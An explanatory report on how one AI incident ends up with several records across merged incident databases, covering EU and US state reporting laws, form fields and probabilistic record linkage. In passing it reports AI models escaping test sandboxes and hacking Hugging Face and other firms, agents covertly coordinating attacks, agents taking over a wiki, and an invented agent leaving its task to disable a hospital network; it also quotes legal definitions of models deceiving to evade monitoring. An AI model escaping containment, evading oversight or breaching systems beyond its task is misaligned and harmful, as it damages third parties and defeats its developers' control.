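# Duplicate and multiply filed reports in merged AI incident databases

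## What a duplicate report is and how one AI incident comes to have several records

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an artificial intelligence system caused or nearly caused harm. Governments compile some of these databases from reports that AI companies must file by law. Non-profit groups and international organisations build others, mainly from press articles. Anyone who merges several databases is likely to find more than one entry for the same event, and the number of entries will then exceed the number of events. Drug regulators, who pool reports of side effects from many companies and countries, have had the same problem for much longer, and much of the research on duplicate reports comes from them.

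Three laws matter most for the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The EU AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. California's SB 53 requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports to a new state office from January 2027, so no incident can yet have been reported under all three laws. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that even within the EU, reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to consolidate them.

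The press-based databases, or news-derived monitors, are public. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles and on human editors to sort them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts articles with software. In spring 2026, by Mengesha and colleagues' count, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly have led to harm). The two collections differ in what they cover and in how they divide news coverage into incidents, so these counts don't show that the OECD knows of six times as many harmful events.

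### Incident, report and record

An incident is one harmful event or one continuous episode, and should be counted once. A report is one submission or article that describes an incident. A record is one entry in a database, which an editor or a program may make from one report or many. The editorial guide of the AI Incident Database treats a report as evidence and an incident number as the database's "normalized account of an event", so a later article about the same event usually becomes another report under the existing number. By spring 2026, contributors had sent in 5,866 submissions, about four for every incident. Counting submissions would measure press interest as much as harm.

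The counts can come apart badly. In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their sandbox, a closed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, an editor gathered the whole affair into one record with twelve reports. The OECD's monitor has at least ten entries from July and August 2026 that deal with the breach in whole or in part:

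- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the earliest
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, which dates the attack to 11–13 July
- 26 July: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, which dates it to 22 July
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, which adds four more platforms
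- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which adds a customer of a second company
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, on months of covert coordination among the agents
- 10 August: *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, on models from four developers
- 19 August: *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, on the company's two-week halt
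- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, on three developers and an investigation by Alabama
- 27 August: *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, on a new mode of OpenAI's programming tool

The last of these looks like a garbled version of the July breach. The monitor's software classed it as only a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although the summary on the same page describes an escape and a disruption at Hugging Face. Excluding the two entries that combine several developers, eight records concern OpenAI's breach. Adding Incident 1604 makes nine records of one incident in a merged database. The average number of records per incident must be far lower, since few incidents get so much press.

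A duplicate is a record that describes an incident already in the database but has not been linked to the earlier record. A second report filed under the first one's number is not a duplicate, because it adds nothing to the count. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines duplicates as unlinked reports of the same case. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of drug reports. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) team, uses the word more broadly, for every report in a set that describes the same event, including the original. The FDA team found 901 duplicates among 2,297 reports, or 39%. But those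 901 reports described 237 cases, so only 664 of them, 29% of the total, were surplus. Published duplicate rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each one uses.

In drug safety, it is fairly clear that reports describe one case when they share the same event, patient, product and time. AI incidents often have no equivalent of the patient. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can reasonably treat the scandal as one incident or treat the harm to each family as a separate incident. If two databases choose differently, their records will not correspond one to one, and no matching method can fix that afterwards.

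### Where the extra records come from

An invented example helps distinguish the sources of extra records. On 1 March 2027, a developer's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, departs from its assigned task and disables a hospital network, injuring patients. The developer learns of the incident on 4 March.

The developer then files with the AI Office, California and New York, so one incident has three records from the developer alone. Each law sets its own deadline and requires its own details, so the three accounts may differ. Filers may also report more than the law requires. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that OpenAI sent to the European Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. The Commission confirmed the filing, though the event does not obviously meet the AI Act's definition of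 a serious incident. Registers can therefore overlap more than a comparison of legal definitions would suggest.

Other people may report the same event. In the hospital case, the company that deployed the agent could file its own account, and a nurse could write to California. The text of SB 53, published by the law firm Sidley, provides a reporting channel for members of the public as well as developers. Such accounts differ because the people who write them know different things. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the breach to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name a developer. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. If both companies had filed with authorities at those times, only OpenAI's report would have named the developer. Both were public statements, however, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox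 and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

A follow-up report, in which a filer updates their earlier report, creates a duplicate when it is not linked to the original. Suppose the developer writes again in April 2027 with a higher number of injured patients, and a clerk opens a new case for the letter. Janiczak and colleagues list this mistake among the ways duplicates enter the FDA's database. Such duplicates are hard to find because a follow-up is meant to change what the first report said.

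Authorities also pass reports to one another. SB 53, in the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, provides for California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services to send reports to the federal government and state agencies, among others. If a federal agency received the hospital report this way and entered it under its own number, a merged database would hold both copies. In drug safety, 42% of the duplicate reports that Janiczak and colleagues examined came from other regulators' databases, compared with 11% of the reports without a duplicate. The reports came from twelve safety reviews chosen for convenience, so the percentages may not hold for the whole database, but the gap is large.

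Press coverage adds records when articles about one incident appear far apart. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles into events, and for four days the monitor adds new articles to the event they belong to. An article that appears later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A language model also compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and can join them, but in the Hugging Face case this check left at least eight entries separate. A 2 March newspaper story about the hospital and a June investigation could likewise become two records.

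A multiply filed incident is one that was properly reported to more than one authority. The filer has done nothing wrong. The developer in the hospital case would break the law if it skipped an authority to avoid double counting. Each register also correctly shows one incident, and the count becomes three only when someone adds the registers together. In *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between replication, the copying of a report for different recipients, and duplication, which replication can cause when the copies end up in one place. They list both mandatory reporting and the merging of databases among the causes of duplicates. Pooling is a realistic prospect for AI incidents too, since the OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor.

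### Similar incidents and articles about trends

If the same faulty agent takes down the networks of two hospitals, those are two incidents, even if the reports look alike. Drug regulators face the same difficulty during vaccination campaigns, when many people of similar age receive the same product within a few weeks. Barrett and colleagues warn that very similar reports from such campaigns are not necessarily duplicates. The same confusion can arise with AI systems because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of one model. Paeth and colleagues describe accident reports about a single model of self-driving car that contain no technical detail to distinguish one crash from another.

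*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, 2022) proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. The AI Incident Database groups variants under the first incident instead of listing them separately. This suits a catalogue of the ways AI fails, where repeated examples of one fault add little, but it makes the number of listed incidents smaller than the number of harmful events. Similar failures involving different developers are listed separately. In a July 2026 case, an Anthropic research model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application during a test. The case has its own incident number in the database, although it closely resembles the OpenAI breach.

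Articles about a trend cause a different problem, because they describe many incidents or none in particular. The OECD entry of 10 August combines cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. An analyst who keeps it as an incident adds an event that never took place. Merging it into the Hugging Face breach as a duplicate would lose any information it has about the other three companies. It is better to attach it as a report to each incident it mentions.

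Human editors sometimes create such composites too. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching records for 2025. Six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were composite stories, including one about a company's statement on its users. The twelve records together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, and the six individual cases can have added very little to that total.

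### Missed matches and false merges

An analyst who merges databases can make two kinds of error. Suppose the AI Office's record of the hospital case is dated 1 March, when the network failed, and New York's is dated 4 March, when the developer found out. If the analyst treats them as separate events, this is a missed match, and the incident is counted twice. Now suppose another copy of the same agent disables a second hospital's network on 3 March. The developer, the model and the type of harm are all the same, and the dates are close. If the analyst joins the two hospitals' records, this is a false merge, and one incident disappears from the count.

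The number of records after merging equals the number of incidents, plus the surplus records left by missed matches, minus the incidents lost to false merges. These errors can cancel out, so a database with ten surplus records and ten lost incidents has the right total but many wrong entries. If the balance between the errors shifts from year to year, the database can also show a trend that did not happen. False merges are harder to notice later than missed matches, because the second hospital no longer has a record in the database that someone might question.

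Outsiders cannot measure either error in the reports that AI companies file by law, because California exempts them from its public records act and neither the EU nor New York requires their publication. The available evidence is indirect. Legal texts and filing forms determine which details two reports of one incident will share. Statisticians have a theory of record linkage, which covers how to decide whether two records describe the same thing when they share no reliable identifier. Drug regulators have tested record linkage methods against duplicates confirmed by human reviewers. For AI incidents, there are attempts to group and merge news-based records, and calculations of how a given error rate changes a count. Older reporting systems in other fields provide evidence about shared identifiers and single filing points.

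## What the reporting laws and forms say about filing one incident more than once

The EU and California already require developers of frontier models to report incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. A developer whose model is available in all four places must report separately to each. None of the four reporting provisions exempts a developer because it has already reported to one of the other three governments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) expressly provides that its duties add to those in other laws.

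### Who must report, to whom and by when

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
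| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which the law firm act legal quotes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act gives no number of days for these models. The deadlines come from a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, allow two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical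 infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers have ten days to report a death to the AI Office, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for the reporting period to begin.

After the first EU report, the developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. An incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. An incident that takes 26 weeks to resolve would produce at least eight reports: one initial, six intermediate and one final.

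The American laws require one report per incident. California's deadline is the longest and runs from discovery of the incident. New York's rule, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), also covers incidents that the developer has good reason to suspect but has not confirmed. Illinois uses the same test. A false alarm can therefore appear in some registers and not others. Suppose a developer suspects that its model caused an injury, tells New York and Illinois within three days, and finds a week later that the model was not involved. The developer would have no incident to report to California, but the two earlier reports would remain on file, and neither statute describes a way to withdraw them.

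In all three states, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency, so the rule can add a recipient that has no part in AI regulation and keeps its records in its own system.

These duties depend mainly on the model and much less on where the harm occurs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such express limit. An accident in Texas could therefore require reports to California, New York and Illinois if the model is available across the country. Article 55(1)(c) and the Code do not state where the harm must occur either, so a cautious developer might well report the Texas accident to the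 AI Office too.

### Which events fall under which law

According to the law firm Freshfields, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on this list, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. A developer that follows the Code may therefore report breaches that it would not report under a strict reading of the Act.

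The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident. The California wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill, and the New York wording in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). The definition, which Illinois repeats, covers four kinds of event:

- access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) without authorisation, if death or bodily injury results
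- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. None of the three statutes defines "loss of control".

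The next table applies these definitions to invented events. In each one, the model is large enough to fall under all four laws and the developer follows the EU Code.

| Event | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes control and seriously injures patients | Yes | Yes |
| An agent escapes control and slightly injures one person | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent escapes control and does $100 million of damage, with no injuries | Yes | Probably not |
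| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no injuries | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | No |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to a user's suicide | Yes | Only if this counts as loss of control |
| A hiring model discriminates unlawfully against thousands of applicants | Yes | No |
| A model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, but has done no harm yet | No | Yes |
| A developer stops an agent just before it would have injured someone | No | No, unless the agent deceived the developer |

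The three state registers should overlap almost completely because the same events qualify for all of them. They will overlap much less with the EU's register. Most of the events that only the EU covers involve harm without physical injury. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face appears to be one of them, because it fits the Code's category for cyberattacks but California did not require OpenAI to report it. An EU record with no match in California is therefore no sign that the matching method failed. An analyst has more reason to recheck a California record with no match in New York.

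Even the state laws do not match completely. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the size threshold for a frontier model, but New York's law has no such clause. Summaries of the laws can mislead anyone estimating the overlap. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists loss of property among the results of lost control that California's definition covers. The enacted text includes only death and bodily injury, so a loss of control that only damages property does not qualify on that ground.

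### What the forms ask

The statutes in California, New York and Illinois require the same four items in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model (use within the developer's own company). They don't require a shared identifier, the developer's name, the model's name, the place or the number of people hurt. An online form would presumably ask who is filing, and the short statement would usually mention the model, but the statutes don't require either name to be in a separate field that a program could compare.

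California already has one confidential portal for both developers and members of the public, according to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page doesn't list the portal's questions, so it doesn't show whether the form has fields beyond the four in the statute. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026, but it is for developers to register before the law takes effect, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust is in charge of it and will also oversee incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

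Registration could still help link duplicate reports. New York and Illinois require large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to list every name they do business under, and both states will publish a list of registered developers. An analyst with access to the reports could use the registrations to recognise that two company names belong to one developer. This would narrow the search for duplicates, but it would not help distinguish between two incidents at the same company. California has no such registration requirement.

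The EU asks for more, and the Code lists nine items. Seven belong in the initial report: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The other two, an analysis of root causes and any related patterns from the developer's monitoring, can follow. The developer must say in the report what it does not yet know.

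Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which EU law regards as a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on this duty does not cover the Article 55 duty. Latham & Watkins notes in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that a company can fall under both, for example if it develops a frontier model and also sells a high-risk product that uses it.

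The draft form for high-risk systems is the most useful of these documents for finding duplicates. The *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has one field for the reference number that the national authority assigns to the incident and another for the type of report, with five options that include "initial", "follow up" and "final". In a section on other obligations, filers state where they have already reported the incident and under which law.

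| Detail | State laws | EU Code, general-purpose models | EU draft form, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | One date | Start and end | Start and end, plus dates of detection and awareness |
| Model or system | Not listed | Model | Name, model, version, serial number and EU database number |
| People affected | Not listed | Victim or affected group | Estimated number of users |
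| Initial or later report | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Authority's reference number | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Other authorities informed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Internal use of the model | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The field for other authorities has space for the name of the authority and the law, but not for the reference number that the other authority assigned. If a company writes "California" there, an analyst learns that a second report exists but must still work out which one it is. That is much easier than searching with no clue, because a California register will probably contain only a few incidents from the same company in the same month.

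A provider can mark its last report as "Final (Non-reportable incident)", one of the five report types, if an investigation finds that the event did not meet the legal test. An analyst who counts initial reports and ignores the report type would include events that the provider later ruled out.

For general-purpose models, the Commission published a different template on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information the Code requires. None of the Code's nine items concerns other authorities. The template also appears to have no field for the stage of a report, since act legal remarks that "one would expect" a clear field for initial, intermediate or final status. If so, the form that frontier developers use for the EU lacks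 the two most helpful fields on the draft high-risk form. This may not matter much within the AI Office, because only a few companies file there and staff can ask them which earlier report an update belongs to, but someone who later receives an export of the reports can't ask the companies.

Across the EU and state regimes for frontier models, the only details that every report should share are a date and a description, and even the date may differ. By one account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a state form would have one of those days and an EU report would have two. The statement of reasons is a poor basis for comparing EU and state reports because it answers a different legal question in each.

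### Rules that add, combine or remove records

If several similar serious incidents occur "within the reporting timelines", the Code allows a developer to include them in the reports on the first one. The Code does not define "similar", and the timelines could mean the first few days or the whole period until the final report. The state laws have no rule for combining incidents. Suppose that copies of one agent disable two hospital networks two days apart. The developer could correctly send the AI Office one series of reports and California two separate reports. A merged database would then have three records for two incidents. An analyst who assumes that each EU record matches at most one California record would link one pair, count the other California record separately, and get the right total of two. But if the database also included the developer's two reports to New York, a program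 that joined everything matching the EU record would count all five records as one incident.

In each of the three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report". Since this is optional, one state may receive a correction that the others do not. The statutes don't require developers to quote a case number or offices to attach the amended report to the original, though a sensible office would attach it anyway.

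New York and Illinois, like California, must give the public a way to report incidents. Under the Code, developers should tell users, other companies and third parties about any direct channel to the AI Office, and should look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases. A record in the AI Incident Database could lead a developer to investigate and file an official report. That report would describe the same event as the record and might repeat its mistakes.

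In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers and violations to the Attorney General, among others, and the law protects them from retaliation. Such a report can cover an incident that the employer has already reported to the Office of Emergency Services.

Authorities in California and Illinois may forward reports to the federal government and state agencies, among others. New York's clause is the broadest because it lets the state's office send reports to any "other governmental entities". The office must also consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Under these clauses, New York could send California a report of an incident that the developer may already have reported there. The statutes do not require a forwarded report to carry the first office's case number. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without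 New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share their confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Such sharing would reveal duplicates if the states compared their files, but would create more if each state entered the others' reports as new cases.

Federal law could reduce the number of filings. Each of the three states can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equally strict reporting requirements, though Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits. A developer may then declare that it will meet the federal standard in place of the state's. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy of every federal incident report at the same time. The Illinois act has no such requirement, and neither does the text of California's section 22757.13 as reproduced by Counsel Stack. An incident that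 a developer reports under a designated federal rule could therefore appear in the federal and New York registers but not in those of California and Illinois. If the states designate federal rules at different times, the number of records per incident will change from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

### Confidentiality and published totals

Outside researchers will not be able to link the official reports. California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws, and New York also exempts copies that its office forwards to other parts of government. In the EU, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to information that developers send to the AI Office under the Code.

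The states must publish reports, however. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The three laws do not require the offices to name developers or models, and they forbid them to include details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

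These totals may not be comparable. The laws require information about incidents but don't specify how an office should treat two reports of the same one. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so two states could receive identical reports and publish different numbers. In Illinois, the total covers incidents that either the Agency or the Attorney General has reviewed, so the two will have to compare their files to avoid counting some incidents twice. California will have a second annual report, in which the Attorney General summarises what employees have disclosed. Adding its numbers to those of the Office of Emergency Services would count some incidents twice.

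The totals also group incidents by the date of review, not the date of the incident. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2027, it must report it to New York by 23 December and to California by 4 January 2028. New York could then include the incident in its January 2028 report, and California in its January 2029 report. To a reader comparing the two states year by year, the incident would look like two, and the published figures would not reveal the mistake.

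### The hospital example under all four laws

In the invented example, an AI agent disables a hospital network on 1 March 2027 and injures patients, and the developer learns of this on 4 March. Suppose the hospital is in California, the agent runs on a frontier model available in all four places, and the developer has already shut it down. The injuries are serious, and the developer treats the damage to the network as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In April, the developer learns that more patients were hurt than it first thought. It resolves the incident on 20 May. The table gives the deadline for each required report.

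| Date in 2027 | Report | Recipient | Documents received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Initial | AI Office | 1 |
| 7 March | Initial | New York | 1 |
| 7 March | Initial | Illinois Agency and Attorney General | 2 |
| 19 March | Initial | California | 1 |
| 3 April | First intermediate | AI Office | 1 |
| April | Amended (optional) | New York, California and both Illinois recipients | 4 |
| 1 May | Second intermediate | AI Office | 1 |
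| 19 July | Final | AI Office | 1 |

The developer makes ten filings, but the authorities receive twelve documents because each Illinois filing goes to two recipients. The incident has twelve records if no recipient links the later reports to the first, and five if every recipient does, or four if the two Illinois offices also keep a joint register. If the developer didn't send the optional amendments, the authorities would receive eight documents.

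Other people and offices can add more documents. A nurse's report to California would be the thirteenth. If California then forwarded the developer's report to a federal agency, and New York did the same with its Attorney General, there would be fifteen. If the agent had still been running on 4 March and putting lives at risk, the developer would also have had to alert an authority such as the police by the next day.

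If the hospital were in an EU country, the developer might have to send its four EU reports to a national authority as well as the AI Office. A further report under Article 73 could follow if the hospital's system counted as high-risk. If the hospital is in California and the AI Office considers harm outside the EU not reportable, the developer would not have to file the four EU reports, leaving eight of the original twelve documents. If all three states designated a federal rule, the initial documents would fall from five to three: one for the AI Office, one for the federal agency and a copy for New York.

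The staggered deadlines also make the reports harder to match. The developer reports to New York and Illinois within three days, when it may not yet know how the agent got into the network. It has twelve more days to investigate before it reports to California. By July the AI Office has a full analysis of the causes and the corrected number of injured patients, while a state that received no amendment still has the first figure. The statutes require the date of the incident, but a developer that does not yet know when the incident began may enter 4 March, the day it found out, and never correct it.

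## The theory of deciding whether two reports describe one incident

Reports filed under different laws may share little more than a date and a description, so an analyst who merges registers has to judge from partial evidence which records describe the same incident. Statisticians developed methods for linking records about people, and the same methods work for events. Here, two records match if they describe the same incident, and they agree on a field if its contents are the same in both. Two records can match yet disagree on a field, or agree on it by chance when they describe different incidents.

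### Rules that require exact agreement

The simplest rule is to link two records only if they agree on every field they share. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) shows how this fails with testimony about killings in El Salvador's civil war, which a United Nations commission collected years later. Three records name a José Flores killed in the same municipality in 1981. The dates given are 29 January, an unknown day in February and 20 March. The records may well describe one man, but under this rule they would count as three victims.

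An analyst could loosen the rule to allow two disagreements among the six fields (given name, family name, year, month, day and municipality). This would link the three Flores records. It would also link any two people killed on the same day in the same municipality, even if both their names differed, so all the victims of a massacre could be counted as one person.

Fixed rules can miss duplicate AI incident reports or join reports of separate incidents. The OECD's entries on the Hugging Face breach give different dates for the attack, so a rule that requires the same date would fail to match some of them, while a rule that ignores dates would join separate incidents at one developer. Both rules give equal weight to every field they compare, although agreement on a date is much stronger evidence than agreement on a broad type of harm. Binette and Steorts cite several studies of health records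 in which probabilistic methods consistently did better than fixed rules.

### The Fellegi-Sunter method

In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues in Canada used a computer to link 34,138 birth records to 114,471 marriage records. No single field was reliable, so they weighed the evidence from names, initials and birthplaces together. By Binette and Steorts' account, the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Ten years later, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office turned the approach into a general theory, which is still the basis of most record linkage. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, describe each field with two probabilities:

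- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records match
- u is the chance that the field agrees if they do not match

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. If filers often enter wrong dates, m for the date is low. If a field has only two possible values, u is about 0.5, and agreement on it is weak evidence that two reports describe the same incident.

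The calculation starts with the odds that a pair matches before anyone looks at its contents. Suppose a set of pairs contains M matching pairs and N others, so the prior odds are M/N. Now keep only the pairs that agree on some field. About m × M of the matching pairs remain, and about u × N of the others. The odds have changed from M/N to M/N × m/u. Among the pairs that disagree, (1 − m) × M matching pairs and (1 − u) × N others remain, so the odds become M/N × (1 − m)/(1 − u). An analyst repeats this for each field:

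odds of a match = prior odds × one factor for each field

The factor is m/u if the field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) if it disagrees. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of a match. Many programs use the base-2 logarithm of each factor, called a weight, because weights can be added. Each extra point of total weight doubles the odds.

Multiplying the factors in this way is correct only if the fields are independent of each other, given whether the records match. For example, an error in the date must not make an error in the category more likely.

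### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose California and New York each receive 20 filings in a year, and 15 incidents appear in both sets. Comparing every California filing with every New York filing gives 400 pairs, of which 15 match and 385 do not. The prior odds are 15/385, or about 0.039. The analyst compares three fields, with these invented values:

| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
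|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.0125 |
| Date, within three days | 0.9 | 0.019 | 47.4 | 0.102 |
| Category of incident | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.267 |

The values of u are those expected by chance if five developers had equally many incidents, incidents were spread evenly over the year, and four categories were equally common. For example, two unrelated dates in a year fall within three days of each other about 7 times in 365.

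If all three fields agree, the odds of a match are 0.039 × 4.95 × 47.4 × 3.2, or about 29 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.97.

Now suppose the developer gave California the date on which the incident occurred, 1 March, and New York the date on which it discovered the incident, 10 March. The dates disagree, so the factor of 47.4 becomes 0.102. The odds fall to about 0.063 and the probability to about 0.06, although the two filings describe the same incident. (In the hospital example from earlier sections, only three days separate the two dates, so they would still count as agreeing.)

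The next table gives the expected number of pairs for every combination of agreement and disagreement.

| Developer | Date | Category | Matching pairs | Other pairs | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | 1.2 | 18.9 | 0.06 |
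| Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees | 0.03 | 4.4 | 0.006 |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | 0.3 | 56.7 | 0.005 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees | 0.01 | 75.5 | 0.0002 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | 0.003 | 226.6 | 0.00001 |

About 20 pairs agree on the developer and the category but not on the date. Only one of them is likely to be a true match, and someone has to read the descriptions to find it because the three fields can't distinguish it from the others.

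The prior odds matter as much as the fields. If each state received 200 filings instead of 20, and 150 incidents appeared in both sets, the 40,000 pairs would have prior odds of about 0.004. Agreement on all three fields would then give a probability of only 0.74, because many more unrelated pairs would agree by chance. With ten times as many filings, the evidence must be about ten times as strong to give the same confidence. Binette and Steorts cite similar theoretical work showing that, in some settings, linkage becomes impossible as files grow unless the number of fields grows too.

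### Thresholds and human review

Fellegi and Sunter divide pairs into three groups with two thresholds. The analyst links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. They prove that, once the analyst has chosen how often to accept each kind of error, no other rule based on the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs for human review.

With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.05, the analyst in the example would link about 11 pairs automatically and reject about 364. A person would read the remaining 25, of which four are true matches. If the reader made no mistakes, the expected errors would be 0.4 false merges and 0.3 missed matches.

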